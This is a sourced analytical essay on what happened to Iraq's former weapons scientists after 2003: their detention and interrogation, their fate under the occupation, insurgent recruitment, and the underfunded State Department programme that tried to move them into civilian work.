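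Taha surrendered on 12 May 2003, according to The Independent. In September 2004 the military was considering releasing her when kidnappers who had beheaded two American hostages demanded that female prisoners be freed. The United States said it held only two women in Iraq, Taha and Huda Ammash, a microbiologist and senior Ba'ath party member. Releasing either woman then would have looked like a concession to the kidnappers.

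The Americans freed both women on 17 December 2005, after holding Taha for 31 months. A week later they were apparently still under American protection, waiting for flights abroad. Dawn reported that Iraq's national security adviser wanted to arrest them again, but a lawyer for Ammash said the Iraqi government had agreed to release the prisoners on condition that they left the country.

### How many scientists were in custody

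Press reports from December 2003 differ on how many scientists the Americans still held. Fox News' *U.S. Still Holds Eight Iraqi Scientists*, an Associated Press story, gives eight, six from the old biological programmes and two experts on delivery systems. Jaffe's *US sponsors Iraqi scientists* gives five and also credits the Associated Press.

Eight is the better figure, because readers can tell from the original story who the prisoners were and where the number came from. The Washington Times (2003) repeated it on 18 December. Jaffe was writing about people with PhDs in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons work, so he may have left out the two delivery experts. That would still leave six. One of the six may not have had a PhD, the Americans may have released someone, or Jaffe may have made a mistake.

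The figure of eight was based on names from Alaa al-Saeed, a chemist who had overseen Iraq's stocks of VX, and his staff at the new science ministry, and was not official. The following September a military spokesman put the number at eight to 12, "depending on how you count". Al-Saadi, for example, was both a missile scientist and a senior official.

### The reasons for holding them

The official reasons for detention changed. In 2003 the main reason was the search for weapons, and Duelfer confirmed two years later that many people had been detained strictly because of their role in the programmes. In September 2004 the military cited a Security Council resolution that allowed it to intern people who threatened Iraq's security, but its spokesman did not explain what threat the scientists posed. When the military released Taha and the others, it said many of the detainees had originally been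 held as war crimes suspects and material witnesses, according to The Daily Star's *'Dr Anthrax' among dozens ex-Saddam officials freed* (2005).

Some of these reasons were legitimate. A detainee could have been involved in chemical attacks on civilians whether or not Iraq still had chemical weapons, and investigators needed witnesses to those crimes. But nobody charged al-Saadi or Taha. Amnesty International said that holding people only to extract information would break international law. In March 2005 Duelfer wrote that the questioning was finished and that certain detainees were "overdue for release".

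Jon Wolfsthal, a nonproliferation analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, had proposed a different approach almost two years earlier. In *Stop Hunting Iraqi Scientists and Start Recruiting Them* (2003), he argued that treating weapons experts as war criminals kept them in hiding, where they might sell their skills or any materials they knew about. He wanted the United States to offer most of them amnesty in exchange for cooperation, and then civilian work, as it had done with former Soviet scientists. The offer would exclude the top managers and anyone responsible for chemical attacks on the Kurds and Iran, because punishing them might deter weapons scientists elsewhere. He also thought that excluding the UN inspectors, who had known many of the Iraqi scientists for years, had made the scientists harder to find.

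Duelfer's account largely supports Wolfsthal, since the threat of trials drove away people who had been willing to talk. The ISG also found that technocrats generally cooperated, but less so if they expected prosecution. But Wolfsthal's plan might not have helped al-Saadi, who could easily have counted as a top manager. Offering people amnesty before knowing what they had done also would not have been simple. A narrower US promise not to prosecute anyone merely for having researched or made weapons would have reassured most experts without protecting those who had ordered or carried out attacks.

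### How the ISG asked its questions

The ISG kept its most important prisoners at Camp Cropper, on the airport site. The military controlled the prisoners and the questioning. Under its standard procedure, a weapons expert, usually outside Iraq, wrote down what he wanted to know, and a trained interrogator asked the questions. This worked for short-term military intelligence, such as the position of enemy troops, but not for the history of a weapons programme. If a prisoner strayed into politics or strategy, the interrogator often cut him off, even though the ISG was trying to find out why Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons.

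In Baghdad the experts and interrogators worked close together, and the experts soon joined the interviews. Some were former UN inspectors who had known the prisoners for years. A British former inspector who led the missile team could quickly tell when an engineer was being evasive. Analysts could also watch four of the six interview booths from outside for signs of deception, according to a briefing released by the DIA.

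The ISG also gave senior prisoners what *Regime Strategic Intent* calls "homework". Several former ministers wrote long answers about how the regime worked, and analysts compared these with captured documents and other people's accounts. After the ISG showed Taha Yasin Ramadan, the former vice president, a document about his role in allocating oil contracts, he gave details of the corruption. Iraq had similarly conceded things to UNSCOM that inspectors could already show.

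The ISG was unusually frank about what went wrong:

- **Turnover.** Some prisoners had four different interrogators and dozens of interviews, often with people who did not know what they had said before. They learned what the Americans wanted to hear about and developed a "party line", such as blaming everything on Hussein Kamel or on Saddam Hussein's son Qusay, both of whom were dead.
- **Contact.** Senior prisoners at Camp Cropper could talk to each other, and one regularly questioned the others after their interviews. They could have coordinated their stories or intimidated one another. Al-Saadi's solitary confinement suggests that this did not apply to everyone all the time.
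- **Records.** Reports were short and late, did not clearly identify the source and stayed on file uncorrected when they turned out to be wrong. One recorded a prisoner's praise for another without mentioning that the two were married. The wife was probably Taha, whose husband, the former oil minister Amer Rashid, was also in custody.
- **Custody.** Prisoners worried about prosecution and avoided incriminating themselves. The ISG warned that they might change their accounts once they were free or on trial.

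The ISG insists that its interviews were "not hostile", and that may be true of its own work. Outside that work, two British intelligence officers questioned a suspected weapons expert at an American detention facility in Baghdad in June 2003. In a letter published by Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, the prime minister listed this interview as the only known case in which British intelligence staff had not followed the principles of the Geneva Convention.

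The FBI avoided turnover with Saddam Hussein by giving him a single interviewer, an Arab-American agent who studied the weapons investigation closely and spent several hours a day with him for months. Duelfer credits this approach with drawing out small pieces of information that other methods would have missed. Doing the same for a hundred prisoners would have been expensive, but keeping one interviewer for each of the few dozen most important prisoners seems feasible.

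### Mahdi Obeidi

Soon after the invasion, the scientist Mahdi Obeidi revealed that he had buried centrifuge designs and sample components in the garden of his Baghdad house after the 1991 war. He had led Iraq's programme to build centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. UN inspectors had known who he was and questioned him, but they never learned about the buried items.

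After the regime fell, Obeidi contacted David Albright, a former IAEA inspector who ran a research institute in Washington, and asked for help reaching the American government. He wanted to take his family somewhere safe. In June 2003 he gave the documents and components to the CIA. American soldiers arrested him that month, even though he was volunteering evidence, and released him soon afterwards. Later that year Obeidi and his family moved to the United States, where he published a memoir, *The Bomb in My Garden*.

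Obeidi said the regime had ordered him to hide the material so that Iraq could one day restart the programme. The ISG's nuclear chapter describes two cases of enrichment scientists who kept documents and equipment, and concludes that they apparently acted on their own, though they expected the work to resume. It is hard to say who is right. Obeidi had a reason to blame his superiors, but Saddam Hussein often gave sensitive orders verbally, so the lack of a written order is weak evidence that no order was given.

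Obeidi's case shows how little an interview can reveal about something only the witness and a few others know. He could describe the old programme accurately and leave out the components buried in his garden. While Saddam Hussein was in power, he could have been killed for telling inspectors about them. He came forward when that danger had gone, he had an intermediary he trusted and he could hope to leave Iraq. His evidence was easy to check, unlike Curveball's claims about mobile factories, because experts could examine the components.

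He was hiding the remains of a nuclear programme that had stopped 12 years earlier. If inspectors had dug up his garden in February 2003, before the war, Washington would probably have presented the find as proof of an active programme.

### What the scientists had said before the war

Al-Saeed, the VX chemist, told the Associated Press in December 2003 that he had given American and British intelligence the same answer as before, that the weapons no longer existed. By then both he and al-Saadi had a strong reason to reveal any weapons they knew about, and al-Saadi might have been able to trade the information for his freedom. Fear of prosecution is unlikely to have silenced everyone, though it could have kept some people quiet. The ISG's searches also found no stockpile.

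Other statements by the scientists and their government did less well:

| Statement before the war | What the ISG found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has no stocks of chemical or biological weapons | No stockpiles | True |
| Iraq destroyed its last Scud-type missiles in 1991 | No evidence that it kept any | Probably true |
| Iraq has no banned missile projects | Designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km and a 1,000 km cruise missile, none of them in production | False |
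| Iraq never put VX into weapons | Prisoners said Iraq had used it against Iran | Probably false |
| The biological staff's account of moving and destroying bulk agent in 1991 | Staff admitted after the invasion that they had concealed what happened | False |
| Iraq destroyed all its biological agent | Not enough evidence to document this | Not settled |

The scientists were more reliable about whether weapons still existed than about what had happened to the weapons or what their missile engineers were designing. Al-Saadi, too, was right about the stockpiles, but in KSL (2003) he claims that he had always told the truth about the old programmes and that nobody had told him what to say. The second claim is hard to believe because he was the government's chief contact with the inspectors.

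The verdict on VX is only "probably" false because it rests on testimony. The ISG says that interviews with prisoners "confirm" the use of VX against Iran, but the prisoners could talk to each other, so their accounts are not fully independent. The missile finding is stronger because investigators had the actual plans or designs.

The ISG also could not determine whether Iraq had moved weapons material to Syria before the war. It thought an official transfer unlikely, and nothing prisoners said supported the idea. But worsening security stopped the investigation before it could rule out a smaller, unofficial transfer.

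The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) also could not establish how many experts there had been. An official from the National Monitoring Directorate said after the war that Iraq had padded its declarations with people who had not worked on the weapons, to confuse inspectors. A senior official from the old programmes put the number of scientists with core weapons expertise at between 600 and about 1,100. If he was right, many of the 3,500 people known to UNSCOM were of little interest, and Iraq's short list of December 2002 was more complete than it looked. The ISG could not verify his figures, and he came from the same programmes that had misled inspectors about their staff.

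## Where the experts went after 2003

Most of Iraq's weapons experts were never in American custody, but many lost their jobs. Nearly all of them had worked for the state before the invasion. Within 13 months of it, looters had wrecked many of their workplaces, and the occupation authority had abolished or broken up their main employers.

### How the old government had kept them

According to Smallwood and Liimatainen, the experts' main employers in 2003, apart from the MIC companies, were the Atomic Energy Commission, ministries and universities. State jobs gave them civil service rank and a salary, and kept them under government control. The government also moved weapons scientists in and out of universities to maintain their skills.

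In the early 1990s Saddam Hussein introduced a "law of scientific patronage" to top up scientists' low pay. Until the war, key scientists received cash twice a year, disguised as academic grants. The Iraq Survey Group found a document naming 136 intended beneficiaries and linked 48 of them to the pre-1991 weapons programmes. Nearly two thirds had no known connection, so a grant was weak evidence that someone had worked on weapons, and the law seems to have protected Iraqi science more generally.

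Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh told the Iraq Survey Group that when he took over the Military Industrialization Commission in March 1997, wages were below subsistence level, staff were dispirited and technical skills were in short supply. He raised salaries, introduced bonuses and brought university academics into the research. He could afford this partly because Iraq was making illicit money from the UN programme that let it sell oil to buy humanitarian goods. The commission's budget rose from 15.5 billion dinars in 1996 to 700 billion in 2002.

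Huwaysh was describing his own success, and he was a prisoner at the time. General al-Saadi, also a prisoner, blamed the MIC's earlier troubles on a lack of money and denied that its technical skills had declined. If al-Saadi was right, some of the staff were still good engineers when they lost their jobs.

### Looting and the occupation's orders

After the government fell, looters stripped laboratories, MIC factories and universities of equipment, furniture, doors, windows and electrical wiring. At Muthanna they removed many buildings piece by piece. In autumn 2004 the ISG visited 16 of 45 sites that might have had equipment with nuclear uses, and found about two thirds of them destroyed or no longer operating. Officials of the National Monitoring Directorate said that staff had also taken some equipment away to protect it.

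*Cooperative Threat Reduction for Conventional Weapons Expertise* (Liimatainen, 2014) describes a 2002 State Department study that predicted the war would destroy many MIC factories but their staff would remain. The study recommended converting the industry to civilian production, on the grounds that "Scientists that can produce Mustard Gas can very well produce medicine." In January 2003, however, a presidential directive gave the Defense Department responsibility for postwar Iraq. The official who had led the study joined the department's planning staff but soon lost his place there, reportedly because he opposed its choice of a new Iraqi leader.

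The Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led body that governed Iraq until June 2004, issued three orders that affected the experts. Order 1 banned senior Ba'ath party members, including many senior people in the Military Industrialization Commission (MIC) and the Atomic Energy Commission, from government jobs. Order 2 disbanded the Atomic Energy Commission. The authority largely ignored the MIC companies for almost a year, until its officials visited them and found that many were no longer viable. In April 2004, Order 75 moved almost 50,000 MIC employees to the Finance Ministry, where they were paid much less and had essentially nothing to do.

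Smallwood and Liimatainen say that most of the experts on banned weapons were among the 50,000, but that the vast majority of the group had made civilian goods or conventional weapons. Even by the senior Iraqi official's higher estimate, only about 2 per cent of the group had core expertise. In his later article, Liimatainen describes all 50,000 as having worked in conventional weapons manufacturing. The earlier description is more convincing, because many MIC companies also made civilian products.

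Ekéus's figure of over half a million MIC workers probably includes workers in the civilian industries that Hussein Kamel merged with the MIC in 1988. The government separated these industries from the MIC again in 1991.

### Civilian work and unemployment

The nuclear staff probably had the best chance of keeping a government job. Most employees of the Atomic Energy Commission eventually moved to a new Ministry of Science and Technology, as did some from the MIC. The Washington Times (2003) reported that in December 2003 the ministry employed about 9,000 scientists, engineers and technicians who had once worked for the Iraqi military and weapons programmes. The figure covers military work of all kinds, so it does not show how many of them were weapons experts.

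A few experts worked for the National Monitoring Directorate and the Ministry of Higher Education. Those at the Directorate held junior posts because of the rules against former Ba'ath members. Some MIC factories were still open, and employees at one were cutting up high-strength aluminium tubes for private customers.

Universities could have taken more of the experts, as they had in the 1990s, and Iraq had at least one university in every province. But the ban on senior party members applied there too, and a former Directorate official told the ISG that people who seemed wealthy, such as the former weapons scientists, faced violence on campuses. The largely secular experts may also have felt out of place as academic life became more religious.

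Many others had no work. Even most members of the American job programme remained unemployed during its first year or so. Some were too frightened to take a job in government or business and preferred to avoid attention.

The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) expected former weapons staff to look mainly for harmless civilian work, in Iraq or abroad. The forecast was reasonable, but nobody has published a count of how many found such work.

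### Emigration

A few well-known experts certainly left Iraq. Hunter and Salama report in *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire* that Jafar Dhia Jafar, the former head of the nuclear programme, moved to the United Arab Emirates. He had helped to restore Iraq's refineries and electricity supply after the 1991 war, so Iraq lost someone who could have helped it rebuild again. Mahdi Obeidi, who had buried the centrifuge parts, had already gone to the United States.

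The Iraq Survey Group thought many scientists would prefer to go to the West. The older ones often had professional contacts in Europe or the United States and spoke the languages, and some had dual citizenship or permanent residence through their families. Other Arab countries had been taking in Iraqi scientists for years.

The State Department's *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts Short-term Program* (2003) announced a job programme intended partly to discourage the experts from emigrating. John Bolton, then under secretary of state for arms control, had told Congress in June 2003 that civilian jobs would also help the United States keep track of them. David Albright, the former inspector whom Obeidi had contacted, argued in 2004 that the US government should get people out of Iraq instead. Albright's advice was probably better for individual scientists, since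 staying in Iraq was dangerous. Iraq would have lost skilled people, but an expert with a job in Europe or America would not have been much harder to trace than one hiding in Baghdad.

American officials were more worried about Iran and Syria. The ISG had very little information that either was recruiting Iraqi scientists, and no reports of any joining a foreign programme to make weapons of mass destruction. Its one specific allegation was that members of the Supreme Council for Islamic Revolution in Iraq, a Shia party, had smuggled a rocket scientist into Iran at the request of Iranian intelligence. The ISG does not name him or say what he did there. If the story is true, his skills may have been fairly recent, because Iraq had been designing missiles until the war.

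According to an article reproduced on the journalist Antony Loewenstein's blog, nobody knew how many scientists Iran or Syria had lured away, because nobody was keeping track. Ray McGovern, a former CIA analyst quoted in the article, said the danger of proliferation had become much more acute since the invasion. There was indeed no reliable count, but McGovern did not identify anyone who had gone.

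### Threats and killings

David Kay gave the clearest evidence that experts were in danger because of their past work. In October 2003, while leading the ISG, he told CNN that one scientist had died in an attack immediately after talking to his investigators, another had survived six bullets, and others reported continuing threats. He did not identify the attackers, but the timing of at least the first attack suggests that the motive was the scientist's contact with the Americans.

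Many other educated Iraqis died in the same period. Hunter and Salama collect several counts, and the ISG cites another from the press:

| Who gave the figure | Period | Number killed |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports cited by the ISG | Up to March 2004 | More than 1,000 professionals and intellectuals |
| Report cited by the Health Ministry, May 2005 | Two years | 25 physicians |
| Ahmed Moosa, a Baghdad engineering professor, September 2005 | From April 2003 | At least 58 professors, 150 doctors and dozens of scientists |
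| Ministry of Higher Education, September 2005 | Two years | 146 university professors |

The figures are hard to reconcile. Moosa counted six times as many doctors as the Health Ministry's report, but the Ministry of Higher Education counted two and a half times as many professors as he did. The ISG declined to confirm the press figure and cited it mainly to show how frightened the technical elite had become.

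None of the counts lists weapons experts separately, so they cannot show whether the experts were in more danger than their colleagues. The victims included teachers of Arabic and history, so weapons work can explain only some of the killings. Kay suggested that kidnappers saw academics as rich, and the ISG reports that one kidney specialist allegedly paid a ransom of $1 million. An Iraqi analyst in London blamed Iranian-backed militias that wanted to punish professors for teaching the old regime's version of events. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, doubted that the insurgents were behind most of the attacks, because he could not see what they would gain.

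The Americans were also a danger to the scientists. Mohammad Munim al-Izmerly, a chemistry professor, died in their custody at Camp Cropper in early 2004. His death certificate listed natural causes, but an autopsy his family requested found that he had died of a brainstem injury, most likely from a blow to the head.

An expert who feared both sides had good reason to move house, avoid official jobs and tell nobody about his past. He would then have been hard to trace even if he had done nothing wrong.

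### The al-Abud network

The best-documented attempt by insurgents to make chemical weapons after the invasion did not involve the old experts. A group that the Iraq Survey Group called the al-Abud network gathered chemicals and people from the local community, hoping to make several agents, including mustard gas, ricin and the nerve agent tabun.

The network employed two chemists. Neither had any connection with Saddam Hussein's programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Other Weapons Threat in Iraq*, and investigators found no sign that the former regime had planned the project. The group failed to make the agents it wanted. The Butler Eagle, a local American newspaper, reported that the insurgents apparently took nine mortar rounds filled with insecticide.

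Even so, the ISG was alarmed by how quickly the group had found money, materials and people with relevant knowledge. It thought that with more time the insurgents might have mastered the work, with "devastating" consequences for American forces. Coalition troops disrupted the project, but its leaders and financiers escaped. In 2005 the American command in Baghdad said it had made no further progress in tracking the group.

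The al-Abud network shows that insurgents wanted chemists and could pay for them, but it should not count as a case of a former weapons scientist joining the insurgency. The two people it recruited had never made chemical weapons. Veterans of Iraq's weapons programs may have been hard to find, unwilling to help or too frightened, or the network may not have looked for them.

In March 2005 the ISG said it knew of only one scientist from the pre-1991 programmes who was helping terrorists or insurgents. It did not give his name or field. It had more reports about Iraqis with general chemical or biological training, including a scientist who had worked on chemical mortar rounds and had no known link to the old programmes.

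Some reports of insurgents with chemical weapons were wrong. Polish troops recovered 41 old rockets in the summer of 2004, and five of those tested contained petroleum and a pesticide. The ISG believed that the Iraqis who handed them over had added the pesticide to get a reward. Insurgents did attack coalition forces with two real chemical rounds from before 1991, but the ISG thought they did not know what the rounds contained, which an expert from Muthanna might have been able to tell them.

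### Later appeals and recruits

Insurgents kept looking for experts for years. In 2006 the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq publicly appealed to Iraqi weapons scientists for help. "We are in dire need of you," he said, and suggested American bases as places to test unconventional weapons. Smallwood and Liimatainen cite the appeal as evidence that it was dangerous to leave the experts without work or money. It also suggests that the group still lacked the experts it wanted three years after the invasion. The appeal alone does not show whether anyone responded.

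At least one man from the old programme seems to have joined al-Qaeda in Iraq before the appeal. In January 2015 US Central Command announced that an air strike near Mosul had killed Abu Malik, a chemical weapons engineer for the Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq. The command said he had worked at Muthanna under Saddam Hussein and joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005.

This is weak evidence about his career, because Muthanna's staff included drivers as well as research chemists. But if the announcement is accurate, he joined the insurgents in the same year that the ISG reported its single case. He may have been that case or a second one that the ISG missed.

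According to Liimatainen, Iraq's prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, said in a February 2014 television interview that former MIC employees were making improvised weapons for terrorist groups in Anbar province. His government was fighting these groups, and linking them to Saddam Hussein's regime would have helped him politically. But the claim is plausible, since some of the bombs and rockets in Iraq seem to have required real skill. Liimatainen points out that bomb makers modified their triggering devices in response to American jamming, and that one group boasted of making a rocket that could shoot down helicopters.

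Neither Maliki nor Liimatainen says how many former employees took part. The allegation concerns people who made conventional arms, so it does not add to the number of chemical, biological or nuclear experts known to have helped armed groups.

### How many experts have no known history

There is no public record of what most of the experts did after 2003. Their exact number is hard to establish because estimates of the original total vary widely. Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* cites an August 2004 State Department report that American job programmes had identified 400 to 500 relevant people. In October 2004, an official said the programmes had "identified and engaged" the overwhelming majority of them. The table shows how many people would remain if everyone the State Department had identified was also on the other lists.

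| Estimate | Number of experts | Number the State Department had not identified |
|---|---|---|
| UN inspectors | About 3,500 | 3,000 to 3,100 |
| American intelligence agencies, 2002 | About 1,000 | 500 to 600 |
| Senior Iraqi official | 600 to 1,100 | 100 to 700 |

Jonathan Tucker, an American bioterrorism specialist, gave a higher estimate of the number of core experts, telling Jaffe that Iraq had trained more than a thousand PhDs in weapons work. That figure is hard to reconcile with UNMOVIC's count of about 60 PhDs in the chemical programme, unless nearly all the others worked on nuclear weapons.

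The number of experts without a known history is probably higher than each row shows. "Engaged" may have meant little more than a conversation, since the American centre in Baghdad had only about 50 members in mid-2004. The first row exaggerates the danger, though, because the UN list was padded and included junior staff. Some of the missing people may have been working quietly at the science ministry.

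### Why one known case says little

In the Iraq Survey Group's *Note for the Comprehensive Report With Addendums*, Duelfer describes the risk from the former staff as small at the time. But the ISG had stopped visiting sites in November 2004 because of the violence, and it then interviewed only members of the National Monitoring Directorate and prisoners at Camp Cropper. A prisoner held since 2003 was unlikely to know which colleagues had since joined the insurgents.

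The ISG's single known case does not show how many experts helped armed groups, because nobody knows how likely investigators were to discover each one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 experts were helping, and that investigators had a 5 per cent chance of discovering each one. They would expect to find one. They would also expect to find one if only two experts were helping and the chance was 50 per cent.

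Insurgent attacks are better evidence of whether experts were helping to make chemical weapons than the number of known recruits, because insurgents could hide a chemist but troops would probably have noticed an effective chemical attack. By March 2005 the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) had recorded only the two attacks with old chemical rounds, neither of which caused casualties. An insurgent captured in Fallujah said his side would have used chemical weapons if it had had them. It is therefore unlikely that many capable experts were helping insurgents make such weapons at that time. This is much weaker evidence about conventional bombs, work for a foreign government or later events.

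Even if almost all the experts found civilian work or stayed at home, one who did not could still pose a serious risk. The ISG thought that few people had the rare skills and that their number was shrinking, but it warned that one or two of them could make a significant difference to a weapons programme.

### Was their knowledge out of date?

In his June 2003 statement, Bolton called the scientists and technicians the biggest remaining threat from Iraq's weapons programmes. Kay and Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, later told Hunter and Salama that they disagreed. Kay said that most neighbouring countries were by then generally more advanced in these fields, and that a government wanting nuclear weapons could get better help from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Ritter thought that Iraqi scientists had never produced efficient or advanced weapons, so he saw little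 reason to worry about them passing on what they knew.

This is a good argument about governments with large programmes, which, as the ISG noted, might also have distrusted foreigners whose loyalty was uncertain. It is less reassuring about armed groups, which had no such programmes. Smallwood and Liimatainen accept that much of the expertise was dated and probably of little value to developed countries with active programmes, but they think it was still valuable to countries starting from nothing, and especially to groups like al-Qaeda in Iraq.

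Al-Abud's failure gives their view some support. Its chemists lacked the experience that a Muthanna veteran would have had, and such experience remains useful even though better methods exist elsewhere. But the group also had no industrial-scale supply of chemicals, and looters had destroyed the plants where the old experts had worked. A veteran could have helped the group avoid mistakes, but it would still have lacked the chemicals and a plant.

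Skills also fade without practice, and most of the chemical, biological and nuclear staff had not worked on weapons since 1991. But the MIC's conventional arms makers were producing ammunition and designing missiles until the invasion. Looters reportedly took truckloads of explosives from the MIC's Al Qaa Qaa plant afterwards. Former MIC engineers who wanted to make roadside bombs therefore had recent experience, and armed groups had explosives for them to use.

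Liimatainen argues that the United States should have offered these people civilian work too. He admits that jobs would not have stopped anyone who supported the insurgents' cause, but thinks they might have kept those who only needed to feed their families from joining the insurgency. This would have been expensive, but the group was tiny compared with the 9 to 14 million people in the former Soviet defence industry, where attempts at conversion had largely failed. The State Department's programme in Baghdad accepted only people with a background in weapons of mass destruction, so almost all of the 50,000 were ineligible.

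## Programmes to move the experts into civilian work

The State Department set up the Iraqi International Center for Science and Industry in Baghdad in the first half of 2004 to move former weapons experts into civilian work, so that they would not sell or lend their weapons skills. This approach is called redirection. By mid-2005 the center had over 120 members, most of them still without a job.

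The fullest accounts come from two men who ran the centre. Alex Dehgan, a zoologist and lawyer, spent January to June 2004 building it and described the work that August in an interview for the United States Institute of Peace's *Iraq Experience Project* (2004). He had only just left and was still hopeful. Peter Smallwood, a biologist, was the centre's executive director from 2004 to 2005. By the time he and Liimatainen published their article in 2011, he knew that most of the promised money had never come.

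### The plan

The State Department announced the programme on 18 December 2003 in the State Department's *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts* (2003). It was to last two years, stop Iraqi scientists from helping "countries of concern" and let them take part in rebuilding Iraq. American officials had agreed to concentrate on reconstruction jobs rather than research. They planned to start with:

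- six workshops, for 100 people each, on what scientists could contribute to reconstruction;
- six training seminars for 25 to 50 people each, partly to find out who had worked on weapons;
- interviews with Iraqi scientists by other scientists;
- contact with experts in Basra and Mosul;
- a demonstration project to remove salt from water.

All this was to cost about $2 million. The workshops alone had 600 places, more than the roughly 500 weapons experts Dehgan later thought worth recruiting.

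### Finding and vetting the members

Dehgan's team arrived knowing little about who the experts were. The Iraq Survey Group at first refused to share its information, and the team was warned to stay away from some of the scientists it was talking to. The team later hired one of those scientists as its science adviser. It started with the National Monitoring Directorate's incomplete lists and a survey of 40 to 50 years of Iraqi scientific publications. The survey could show who had useful knowledge, but not who had used it to make weapons.

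After that, recruitment depended largely on recommendations. Scientists came to the centre, handed over their CVs and suggested colleagues. Staff talked to each one for a couple of hours, because some had worked for the MIC without a direct connection to the weapons programmes. About a dozen of Iraq's most senior scientists formed an advisory committee to recruit and vet new members and review their proposals. The former head of the Directorate, who knew a great deal about the weapons staff, joined too.

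People who had worked together for decades were well placed to expose an impostor, but they could also favour their friends. American intelligence agencies provided an outside check, at least in later years.

Dehgan says he initially hired 50 scientists. This fits Smallwood and Liimatainen's account, in which the centre had the committee and another 40 members by the end of June 2004. The centre had reached about a tenth of Dehgan's target in six months and about a quarter after another year.

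Dehgan also persuaded American and Iraqi officials that the ban on senior Ba'ath party members should not apply to the centre. Some of the most important scientists were at home without a salary, and he says Iranians and insurgents were approaching them. The exemption let the centre pay these scientists, but it does not seem to have let ministries hire them. This was a serious limit because ministries hired most of the centre's members who found work.

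### From stipend to job

Each member received a stipend. Dehgan would not say how much, but said it was a decent wage by Iraqi standards and more than the scientists had earned under Saddam Hussein. But the old government had also given people houses and cars, and insurgents were offering far more than the centre.

Members included technicians and engineers as well as senior scientists. Dehgan wanted the technicians because some of them knew more that would be useful for making a weapon than senior scientists did, since a senior scientist runs a laboratory and may no longer operate the equipment.

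The centre tried several ways of finding them work. Dehgan grouped members into teams that mixed disciplines, and Paul Bremer, head of the occupation authority, wrote to the ministers offering the teams' help. The centre was already paying the members' salaries, so a ministry could try out a team for free. For those who preferred business, Dehgan planned a venture capital programme and a course in basic economics, since almost all Iraqi science had depended on the state. He also planned research grants to re-equip looted laboratories and travel grants for conferences abroad.

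Smallwood added workshops on basic skills. Most members did not know how to use the internet, and very few had written a funding proposal. Their ideas ranged from repairing a university materials laboratory to building water treatment plants and restarting pesticide factories. Pesticide production would have suited former weapons chemists, but it was close to their old work, since the Samarra weapons site had begun as a "pesticide" producer. Dehgan knew that some businesses might have military uses, but thought it more important to stabilise the country.

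The scientists sometimes did better without American help. Dehgan asked the advisory committee to name Iraq's most urgent scientific problems, but its members kept giving him their own research proposals. At the third meeting he left the room, and by the time he returned they had split into working groups and produced a list he thought was great, with electricity among the priorities.

### The missing money

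Members wrote their proposals in the expectation that someone would pay for the best ones. Smallwood and Liimatainen describe what happened to the funds:

| Source | Expected | Received |
|---|---|---|
| State Department's emergency disarmament fund | $2 million | $2 million |
| Further money from the US government | $20 million | None |
| Development Fund for Iraq, which held Iraqi oil money | $37.5 million | None |

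The programme got $2 million in emergency money, about 3 per cent of the $59.5 million its staff had hoped for. That comes to about $16,700 for each of its 120 members, but they received much less because the money also paid for the office, its staff and equipment, and the work of the Civilian Research and Development Foundation, an American non-profit that helped run the programme. The full amount would have provided about $119,000 for each of the 500 experts in Dehgan's estimate, enough to start some of the larger projects.

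Other announcements made the effort look even better funded. In December 2003, Jaffe reported a programme of "at least $22 million", which included money that nobody had yet approved. Hunter and Salama cite an occupation authority plan to spend between $102 million and $113.4 million on keeping and redirecting weapons staff from 2003 to 2006, but they found it difficult to trace how much went towards employing scientists.

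The White House asked Congress for no new money for the programme in its first few years, partly because these figures led officials to believe wrongly that it already had plenty. The centre could not fund any of the large proposals, and its members began to lose trust in it.

### Why most members stayed unemployed

During Smallwood's first year, ministries hired about two dozen members for their technical skills and universities hired a few more, for a total of about one member in five. Lack of money was probably the main reason among many for the poor result.

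For most of the first year, one American ran the programme in Baghdad alongside other duties at the embassy. Dehgan left in June 2004 and Smallwood did not arrive until August. The State Department had nobody to send in the meantime, partly because it suddenly had to start a similar programme in Libya. Smallwood and Liimatainen write that relationships cooled during the gap, the experts lost confidence, and information and materials went missing. Dehgan had great faith in the Iraqi staff who kept the centre open, but he thought it was bad to have no American there. The staff could look after the building and the members but could hardly lobby Washington for the missing $20 million.

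Ordinary administration was very hard. At first there was no way to transfer money into Iraq, so Dehgan flew to Kuwait and carried back large amounts of cash. He eventually arranged transfers through a Kuwaiti bank that had bought control of an Iraqi one. Computers he ordered through the government's normal contracting process had still not arrived when he gave his interview.

Dehgan blamed the State Department's lawyers for the worst delay. In January 2004 he proposed making the centre an intergovernmental organisation, like the science centres in Russia, with the United States, Britain and the occupation authority as founders. The lawyers thought this too risky. After six months they recommended the same thing, but by then the authority had dissolved. Only Dehgan's side of the dispute is available. He thought international status would have made the centre less of a target. It might not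 have protected the members much, though, because gunmen were also killing Iraqi academics who had no known connection with the Americans.

American agencies competed for the same scientists. According to the United States Institute of Peace interview, some officials in the Defense Department opposed the State Department's role, and staff advising the new Iraqi science ministry were separately trying to contact weapons scientists in detention. Within the State Department, the science adviser's office made a rival proposal for a mentoring scheme. Alnajjar, Munir and colleagues (2004), in *International Initiative to Engage Iraq's Science and Technology Community*, surveyed nearly 200 Iraqi scientists, whether or not they had worked on weapons. They collected over 450 project ideas and reduced them to about 170, but had not yet found funding for them. Several groups were asking Iraqi scientists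 for proposals, but hardly any funding followed.

Jobs were scarce even for people who had never worked on weapons. Alnajjar and colleagues report that the science ministry had 10,000 employees but office space for only a fifth of them. Others waited in gardens, car parks and lobbies to make sure they were paid.

Insurgents were willing to kill people for cooperating with the centre. Dehgan tried to keep a low profile by renting a house outside the fortified Green Zone and driving a battered Iraqi car. Violence grew rapidly during Smallwood's tenure and limited where American staff could go. The centre's task became almost impossible because it had to introduce members to employers while many members were trying to avoid notice.

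They also had reason to fear the Americans. Anyone who joined had to tell the US government about his weapons work, and the same government was holding weapons scientists at Camp Cropper. Many experts wondered whether the redirection officials had come to help or imprison them. As Dehgan stressed, his programme, unlike the Iraq Survey Group, never forced anyone to cooperate, but he did not control the soldiers.

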